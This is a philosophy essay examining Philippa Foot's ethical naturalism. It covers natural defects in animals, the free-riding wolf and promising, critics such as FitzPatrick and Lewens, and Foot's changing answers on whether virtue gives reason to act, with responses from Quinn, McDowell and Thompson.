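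### The blue tit's patch

Without some restriction, too many things count as defects under Thompson's rule. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Foot assumes that the round blue patch on a blue tit's head plays no part in the bird's life, so a blue tit without one would be unusual but not defective. But a peacock without a bright tail is defective, because he needs one to attract a mate. In a similar example from Millum, the heart pumps blood and makes a "lub-dub" sound, but a silent heart would not be defective if it pumped properly.

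Foot therefore counts a missing feature as a defect only if the feature matters to the life of the kind. In plants and non-human animals, this means the feature contributes, directly or indirectly, to self-maintenance or reproduction. As Land (2019) puts it, having a function distinguishes the traits that can ground an evaluation from those that can't.

Foot's choice of the blue tit as an example was probably unlucky. The University of York reports that male blue tits prefer females whose crown feathers strongly reflect ultraviolet light, and that brightly coloured mothers had lower levels of stress hormones during hard periods of chick-rearing. If the crown patch helps a bird find a mate, a bird without it is defective by Foot's test. Her mistake doesn't undermine the test, but it shows that philosophers need help from people who study the animals to tell which features matter.

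Whether a feature is a defect depends on its general role, not its effect on one occasion. Levy (2009) explains that a slow deer is defective even if, one day, a swift deer runs into a trap and the slow one doesn't. Foot told Voorhoeve that there was some "play" in the choice of circumstances. City foxes need less speed, so the standard for foxes may change. But a predator that lacks fierceness may still be defective, even if its mildness is useful in a zoo.

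A feature may also matter to the life of the kind while exposing the individual to harm. Bull elk fight for control of a harem, and the fights often injure them. Lott (2018), in *Foot's Grammar of Goodness*, distinguishes the injury, which is bad for the elk, from the fighting, which belongs to the characteristic life of elk and so to their good. He argues that we can't judge that way of life by an independent standard of harm, because an injury is whatever damages an elk's capacities or prevents it from living as elk do. This keeps Foot's account consistent, but "good" in her sense then differs from comfort or safety.

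### From wolves to promises

Foot's next example is a wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt. This wolf may be safer and better fed than the others, but Foot considers it defective because wolves live by hunting together. Levy pairs it with a honeybee that does not dance. Foot needs cases like these because justice often requires the just person to give something up. If only traits that benefit their possessor were naturally good, she could not count justice among them.

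To apply this to human beings, Foot borrows Anscombe's notion of an Aristotelian necessity, something a kind of living thing needs because its good depends on it. In a passage quoted in the forum discussion *Furthering Philippa Foot*, she says that plants need water, birds need to build nests, and lionesses need to teach their cubs to kill. Anscombe's example for humans is making promises. People need to get others to do things, and physical force can secure only a small part of what they need. Promises can secure more, but only if people generally treat having promised as a reason to act. So human beings need to keep their word, and someone who breaks promises whenever it benefits them lacks something on which human good depends. Eckert (2025) stresses that this is not a statistical claim, and that we don't need sociology to understand what keeping a promise means.

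A wolf that shirks has no view about whether it should hunt. According to Foot, animals go for the good things they see, while human beings "go for what they see as good". Human beings can therefore be good or bad at recognising reasons and acting on them. Thompson compares this capacity to eyesight. A human being who can't see a tomato ripening has defective eyesight, but a house cat that can't see it doesn't. Similarly, Foot thinks that a person who doesn't treat "I promised" as a reason to act has a defect of the will. She calls such defects vices. People can be blamed for vices but not for colour-blindness, because a person's will is attributable to them in a way that their eyesight is not.

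Foot denies that human good consists in survival and reproduction. She says that being unable to have children is a defect, but that choosing not to have them need not be a defective choice, "because human good is not the same as plant or animal good". Otherwise nuns and contented childless couples would have defective wills. But without survival and reproduction as the standard, she can't test human traits the way she tested those of birds. A biologist can find out whether a peacock's tail helps him to mate without any view about how peacocks should live. Judging whether chastity or generosity matters to human life is much harder without some prior idea of what a good human life contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Foot says that she never meant to rely on a morally neutral, biological notion of flourishing.

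Promising is Foot's strongest case, because people with very different ideas of a good life all need others to keep their word. But this need supports a general practice of keeping promises, which can survive a few cheats. Foot has to say that the cheat is defective for the same reason as the free-riding wolf, so her argument depends heavily on whether she is right about the wolf.

### Does biology support the comparison?

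Several critics think she is not, or at least that biology doesn't support her. The Stanford Encyclopedia names William FitzPatrick, Jay Odenbaugh and Tim Lewens, and refers readers to Jessy Jordan's *The Metaethics of Virtue Ethics* (2026) for an overview of the wider controversy over Foot's naturalism.

FitzPatrick argues that natural selection has shaped organisms primarily to replicate genes. This would explain the elk's fights, since the winner passes on his genes even if fighting shortens his life. But if the ultimate function of a trait is to spread genes, a human tendency to cheat when nobody is looking may be serving that function, and so may cruelty to rivals if it left the cruel with more descendants.

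Variation within a species raises a different problem. Selection can maintain several ways of life in one population, so free-riding might persist as a minority strategy among wolves. *John Hare's God's Command*, on the website Moral Apologetics, summarises Hare's argument that whether a trait is adaptive depends on contingent circumstances, so there is no determinate answer to whether the free-riding wolf is defective.

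In a 2020 paper, Lewens asks what makes any Aristotelian categorical true. "The human being lives to 60" and "The human being lives to 110" can't both be true, but neither statistics nor evolutionary history is supposed to settle which is. He is willing to grant that we have to think about organisms in terms of life forms, but denies that this shows life forms exist independently of our thinking.

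Foot can answer FitzPatrick by separating the question of how a feature came to exist from the question of what part it plays in the lives of the animals that now have it. William Harvey, who knew nothing about evolution, could still discover that the heart pumps blood. Thompson jokes that even if God had created an animal because he wanted plenty of pink fur along the Monongahela River, the correct description of how the animal's parts serve its life would not change.

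This answer means that Foot can't use evolutionary history to tell a function from a side effect, so she needs another way to do it. Parisa Moosavi has looked for one in "organisational" theories, which hold, roughly, that a part has a function if it helps to maintain the organism that in turn maintains the part. The heart fits this description well, but the sound it makes doesn't. The peacock's tail fits less well because it does nothing to keep the peacock alive, so the theory has to be extended to cover reproduction, and it would have to be extended much further to cover keeping a promise to a dying man.

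Other defenders, including John Hacker-Wright, Micah Lott and Jennifer Lockhart, argue that biology itself relies on life forms. When a textbook describes the life cycle of the monarch butterfly, it doesn't report what happens to most monarchs. Thompson remarks that if most of them completed the cycle, we would soon be wading through them. This is a good reply to the view that Aristotelian categoricals are a relic of old field guides. It is less effective against Lewens, because it shows that biologists need some such sentences but not which ones are true. To settle that, defenders have to appeal to observations of how organisms live, which sometimes leave the matter open.

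Categoricals can also allow for variation. Thompson's narrator says that the bobcat has "two to four" cubs, so a litter of two is not defective, and a categorical about human lifespan can give a range too. A categorical can also describe males and females separately, or say that an animal does one thing in a cold climate and another in a warm one. But with each allowance, fewer things count as defects. If shirking is a stable strategy among wolves, perhaps the true categorical is "Wolves hunt with the pack or live off those that do", and the free-riding wolf is not defective. Foot would have to show that the pack's dependence on hunters makes hunting the standard even for the wolves that shirk. That is plausible, since shirkers can eat only if others hunt, but the facts about wolves don't make this description the only possible one.

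The most secure defence is that the standard for the human will doesn't come from biology. Hacker-Wright, in *Philippa Foot's Metaethics*, thinks that readers often misunderstand the role of the concept "human" in Foot's ethics, and that the key to understanding it is her "grammatical" method, which studies how our judgments fit together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Lott argues that Foot's view lets ethics stay independent of other subjects, and is even compatible with irreducible facts about what we should do. Moosavi objects that this defence loses what is distinctive in Foot, who treats human beings as part of the natural order.

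If Lott is right, the success of cruel or dishonest animals is no evidence against Foot, because reproductive success does not measure whether a human will is good. But then the honest bee and the loyal wolf show only that a judgment about the will could have the same form as a judgment about roots or eyesight. They are not evidence that promise-breaking is a defect, so that claim has to rest on Anscombe's argument about what people need from one another.

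## Does being a good human being give a person reason to act?

Suppose Foot is right that someone who breaks promises whenever it benefits him has a natural defect. He may accept this and still ask why he should care. Foot gave three different answers over 45 years, and in *Rationality and Goodness* (Foot, 2004) she admitted that she had struggled unsuccessfully with the problem throughout her philosophical life.

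### Injured hands and the tight corner

Foot's first answer comes in the second half of *Moral Beliefs*. Non-cognitivists thought that a person could accept all the facts cited in favour of an action and still refuse to draw any conclusion about what to do. Foot replied with the example of physical injury. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she held that an injury impairs the working of a part of the body, and that everyone has reason to want a working body because they need it for almost anything they might try to do. A conscript might be glad of a broken hand that kept him out of a war, but he would rather have stayed at home with his hand intact. So "this will injure you" states a fact and also gives the hearer a reason to act, whatever he wants at that moment.

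Foot argued that people need the virtues in the same general way. Someone who can't face danger or resist a passing pleasure will fail at much of what he sets out to do. Justice is harder to explain this way because it often benefits other people. But Foot thought that everyone gains from mutual respect and keeping promises, because we pursue nearly all our aims among others who can help or obstruct us. She was answering Thrasymachus, who maintains in Plato's *Republic* that injustice is more profitable than justice. In a passage reproduced on the website Quotewise, she accepts that if nobody can show that every person needs to be just, "justice can no longer be recommended as a virtue".

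The obvious objection is that a person may have no reason to act justly in what Foot calls a tight corner, where doing so would harm him badly. In *Moral Beliefs* she replied that we should compare whole dispositions, not single acts. Someone who was just only when it benefited him would have to be constantly vigilant to hide this from everybody. A person who is really just can't make an exception for the day when acting justly might kill him. If that day comes, he has been unlucky, as a brave man is unlucky when his courage leads to his death.

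This gives most people a reason to become just, but it doesn't give the person in the tight corner a reason to do the just thing now. If he could set his justice aside for one afternoon without anyone finding out, it would be in his interest to do so. Even the reason to become just depends on circumstances. A member of a powerful group may lose little by cheating people who can't retaliate, whereas he would lose a great deal without the use of his hands.

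Foot later said that her early view failed in the case of justice, because a just person must be ready to act against his own interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Philippa Foot* reports Gavin Lawrence's observation that the early view had already allowed for this. It defended justice on the ground that being just generally serves a person's interests, and Foot never argued that such a defence was inappropriate.

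### A villain who is not inconsistent

In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), Foot withdrew her first answer. She says in a footnote that she was wrong to think she had to show that virtue benefits the person who has it, but that the rest of *Moral Beliefs* can stand. So she still believed that facts about human good and harm limit what can count as a moral judgment, and gave up only the claim that everyone has a reason to act on such judgments.

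Immanuel Kant distinguished hypothetical imperatives, which depend on what a person wants, from categorical imperatives, which apply whatever the person wants. Advice to a traveller to take a certain train is hypothetical, since we have to withdraw it if we learn that he isn't going where we thought. Moral judgments seem categorical, since we don't withdraw "You should not lie" when we learn that a lie would suit someone's plans.

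Foot points out that rules of etiquette have this feature too. For example, people should answer a third-person invitation in the third person, and this rule still applies to someone who thinks it is nonsense. A club secretary who tells a member that he shouldn't bring ladies into the smoking room won't withdraw this on hearing that he is resigning tomorrow. Yet hardly anyone thinks that these rules give a reason to act to people who care nothing about manners or the club. So even if we don't withdraw a "should", it may not give everyone a reason to act, and those who think the moral "should" is different have to explain why.

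Foot could find no good explanation. She thought people act irrationally when they defeat their own purposes, which an amoral man need not do. He "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". When people insist that we simply have to do what morality requires, she suspected they were reporting a feeling left by strict moral teaching. A person can feel as if he is falling without believing that he is moving downwards, and he can feel bound in the same way. She also thought that people who say the amoral man ought to care are trying to give "ought" a magic force. Here she cited Anscombe's *Modern Moral Philosophy*, though she said her own view was different.

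Kant feared that without categorical imperatives people would act morally only out of self-interest. Foot replies that a person may simply want others to be well, or love truth and liberty and want everyone to receive a minimum of respect. She suggests thinking of ourselves as volunteers in a common cause. She says the citizens of Leningrad held out through the siege even though only their shared devotion to the city protected them from the German army, and they might not have had that devotion.

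Her critics thought this left no way to defend morality against people who don't volunteer. The comparison with etiquette also has a less obvious weakness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Foot continued to think that everyone has reason to look after their own interests, whatever they desire. A man therefore has reason to provide for his old age even if he doesn't care what happens to him in ten years' time, but he has no reason to help a neighbour he doesn't care about. Foot needed to explain why reasons of self-interest can exist without a matching desire but reasons to help others can't.

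### The farm boy and Quinn's question

In *Natural Goodness* and *Rationality and Goodness*, Foot concluded that her 1972 paper had relied on a mistaken theory of practical rationality, the standard by which we judge choices reasonable or unreasonable. She tested such theories against a letter that a farm boy from the Sudetenland wrote to his parents on 3 February 1944. The Nazis had condemned him and a friend to death for refusing to join the SS. He wrote that they would both rather die than "stain our consciences with such deeds of horror".

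One popular theory bases a person's reasons on what they desire now. The boy did say that he would rather die than join. But if this preference is enough to make his choice rational, then any choice is rational, because people always prefer what they choose in that thin sense. If it isn't enough, we also have to weigh his desire to live and his fear of hanging, which Foot thinks it quite unrealistic to suppose had disappeared. A defender of the theory might reply that he still wanted most of all to avoid taking part in wrongdoing. But then a boy who wanted most of all to live would have had good reason to join, and Foot wants to say that refusal was rational for anyone in that position.

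Another theory bases reasons on a person's own good over a whole life, so the remorse he might have felt afterwards also counts. But Foot thinks there is always some special pleading in the claim that such remorse would outweigh everything he lost. She had made a similar appeal to self-interest in 1959, and now says that we can't deal honestly with the case that way.

Foot found a way forward in the work of her friend Warren Quinn, an American philosopher. His argument runs roughly as follows:

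1. We treat practical rationality as a kind of master virtue, which has authority over how we act.
2. If it consisted only in satisfying our desires or securing our own well-being, a person could exercise it perfectly while acting disgracefully.
3. A capacity of that sort would not deserve such authority.
4. So if practical rationality is as important as we think, it doesn't consist only in those things.

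Philosophers had usually started with a theory of rationality and tried to make moral action fit it. Foot follows Quinn in reversing the order. If a theory makes the farm boy's choice look irrational, she concludes that the theory is defective. She thinks people already reason like this about prudence. When someone risks her future for a trivial passing desire, we call her foolish, even if a theory based on present desires can't explain why. This removes the difference between self-interest and justice that the 1972 paper left unexplained.

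Foot accepts that other reasons can sometimes outweigh moral considerations. Having made a promise is a reason to keep it, but she says that a long-awaited opportunity may justify breaking a trivial promise. She also says that a soldier in enemy hands may lie to save himself.

A follower of Hume could reject Quinn's first premise and say that rationality is just efficiency in getting what one wants. But then calling a cruel man rational doesn't praise him, and calling the farm boy irrational doesn't criticize him, so the original worry is much weaker. Quinn's argument is less useful against someone who doubts that joining the SS was shameful, and Foot accepts this limit. She is addressing a "moral doubter", who agrees that justice is a virtue but wonders whether he has reason to be just in the tight corner, and not Thrasymachus, who denies that justice is a virtue.

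The reversal also needs some restriction, or a stickler for manners could reject every theory of rationality that permits rudeness. Thompson, in *Apprehending Human Form*, explains how an appeal to human nature is meant to supply this restriction. Calling an action unjust attributes a defect of the will to the agent, whereas calling it unfeminine or "not done" relies on a convention.

### McDowell's wolf

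Hlobil and Nieswandt spell out how Foot gets from this evaluation of the will to an "ought". Applied to a promise, their account has four steps:

1. Human nature determines which pieces of practical reasoning are sound in a human being.
2. It is sound for a human being to reason from "I promised" to keeping the promise.
3. A fact is a reason for an action if reasoning from the one to the other is sound, so the fact that I promised is a reason for me to keep my promise.
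4. If no other reason outweighs or equals it, I ought to keep my promise.

Many critics have asked why anyone should care about being a good human being. Hlobil and Nieswandt reply that Foot never tells anyone to aim at this. The farm boy's reason for refusing was what the SS did. Facts about human life explain why this was a reason, but he didn't have to think about them, just as someone can draw a valid inference without being able to prove that it is valid.

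In *Two Sorts of Naturalism* (1995), John McDowell imagines a wolf that acquires reason. The wolf may know that wolves need to hunt together and also notice that he could lie idle and still take his share. "Wolves need to hunt together" describes the kind, so it doesn't follow that this wolf needs to hunt, just as it doesn't follow from "human beings have 32 teeth" that I have 32. Before he could reason, the wolf joined in. Now he can consider other ways of behaving and ask why he should do what wolves do. Once an animal has reason, McDowell says, the nature of its species "abdicates from a previously unquestionable authority" over what it does. He thinks a good upbringing enables people to recognise real ethical reasons, but that facts about the species can't provide a foundation for them.

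Hlobil and Nieswandt think the wolf's question is ambiguous. If he wants a further reason to hunt, he can ask the same question about every reason we give him. If he wants grounds for believing that the pack's needs are a reason to hunt, his question is theoretical, and a theoretical answer may appeal to his life form. This would be a good reply to someone who demanded a reason behind every reason, but the wolf may be asking something more modest. He already knows one way of deciding what to do, by looking after himself, and wants to know why reasoning that way would be a defect.

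The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes to Lott the view that nature is a norm for our reasoning but not directly for our actions. When we deliberate, we already rely on some conception of living well as a human being, rather than finding out what the species does and copying it. Part of moral reflection is to make this conception explicit and criticise it. On this view, people who step back from their nature are still using a human capacity, and they can use it well or badly. The reply works better for us than for the wolf, because facts about wolves that can't reason may not show how a reasoning wolf should think. But the reply doesn't yet show that a human being who reasons only from his own interests is reasoning badly.

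### Does "human good" already include the virtues?

To show this, Foot appeals to what human good depends on, and critics call this circular. If living well as a human being includes living justly, she can't use human good to prove that justice is a virtue. Hlobil and Nieswandt partly concede the point, saying that nobody could pick out flourishing human beings to study without already knowing something about good practical reasoning.

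Foot could try to describe human good without mentioning the virtues. In her 1977 article on euthanasia she listed some basic human goods, none of them a virtue: enough to eat, rest at night, the support of a family or community, hope for the future, and work that isn't far beyond one's strength. She also observed that places without justice and charity tend to be wretched, as Sicily was under the Mafia. This supports the claim that human beings need justice without circularity.

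But such an argument may not cover the farm boy's case. A community could probably enjoy all these goods even if most of its members would do something unjust to save their own lives. Foot could answer that regimes like Hitler's rely on people doing exactly that. This is a fair point about the SS, but it is less convincing where one person's injustice would make little difference. To show that the just choice is right in every such case, she needs a richer idea of human good, and it is hard to see what she could add except that people who live well don't commit injustices.

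*How to Be an Ethical Naturalist* identifies a related dilemma. If naturalists emphasise that their norms are objective facts about the species, they fail to show how those norms can guide a person deciding what to do.

Thompson's response is to say which parts of Foot's theory need an argument of this kind. In *Three Degrees of Natural Goodness*, he divides it into three layers, each of which depends on the one before:

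- Logical Footianism is the claim that practical reason could be characteristic of a natural life form, as sight is, and that what counts as reasoning well could vary from one life form to another.
- Local Footianism is the claim that human beings characteristically act on some considerations that aren't about how to get what they already want.
- Substantive Footianism is the claim that in human beings these considerations include justice, benevolence and prudence, roughly as in the traditional list of virtues.

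A follower of Hume could accept the logical claim but hold that human beings reason only about means to their ends. Thompson thinks Foot can answer by pointing to how we talk. We call people's choices unreasonable, and advise them against those choices, without first closely studying their aims. Once we see that such judgments could be true of some possible creature, we have less reason to assume they are all false of us.

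Immoralists can accept both the logical and the local claim. Callicles, in Plato's *Gorgias*, thinks that there are standards of human excellence but that ordinary justice isn't among them. Thompson thinks that our treating considerations of justice as reasons is part of what makes us the kind of creature we are, and so part of what makes them reasons for us. He denies that we discover the place of justice in human reasoning by studying human life closely, and he doesn't claim to refute Callicles with facts about the species. He concludes that our confidence in justice must "at a certain level, be groundless". In his view Foot and McDowell agree, though Foot often writes as if she were offering a justification.

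### Knowing the human form from within

If we don't learn about justice by studying human beings, Thompson has to explain how else we could know anything about our life form. *Apprehending Human Form* begins with an imaginary species, the umbrella jelly. A biologist can learn how it lives only by observing specimens. But you can know that you are hungry without observing yourself, and a man who has just got up from the kitchen table can know that he is taking his camera upstairs before there is much to see. Thompson argues that hunger and intentional action are possible only for an animal whose life form includes those capacities. So by reflecting on your own case, you can learn something about human beings that a Martian could learn only by observing us. Knowledge of how human practical reason works when it works well might similarly be knowledge of the species without being biology.

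On this view the standard is specific to human beings, so Thompson accepts that Callicles could be wrong about us and right about Martians. We know no more about what would count as a reason for a Martian than about what would count as good eyesight in one.

Ometto groups Thompson with Anselm Müller and others as "sophisticated" naturalists, who try to improve on Foot's rather naive account of how knowledge of human nature figures in a person's own reasons for keeping a promise. Thompson claims only to have made room for such a view. His examples don't take it much further, because everyone who reflects on hunger finds that human beings get hungry, whereas Callicles reflects on human life and finds that justice is a set of shackles. Thompson admits that we can judge which practical thoughts are sound in a human being only by using our own basic practical judgments, which come from our upbringing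 and reflection, but Callicles could say the same of his judgments. A majority wouldn't settle the matter either, since an Aristotelian categorical can be true even when most members of the kind don't fit it.

### Is Foot's view still a form of naturalism?

Moral naturalists, as the term is most commonly used, believe that there are objective moral facts and that these are natural facts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006). Lott's 2020 defence of Foot keeps ethics independent of other subjects, but this doesn't by itself make Foot a non-naturalist. Nicholas Sturgeon also denied that ethics reduces to another science, yet he regarded it as an empirical inquiry into natural facts. However, Lott also allows for irreducible facts about what we should do, and the claim that good practical reasoning grasps such facts is central to non-naturalism. Jonathan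 Dancy noted in 2006 that the two positions might be compatible.

Moosavi (2022) reads Foot as holding that sound ethical reasoning tracks what it is to be good as a human being, a living thing with a capacity for practical reason. This reading makes Foot a naturalist, even if empirical science can't replace ethical reflection.

Moosavi's reading fits Foot's comparison of the will with roots and eyesight better than Lott's does, but it is hard to combine with Thompson's claim that we don't discover the authority of justice by studying human life. Thompson says that a Martian could learn by observation the same facts about hunger and thought that we know from within. If it could also learn that injustice is a defect in human beings, then observation could in principle settle our dispute with Callicles. If it couldn't, this fact would be very unlike the other facts about a life form, and it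 would be less clear why it counts as a natural fact.
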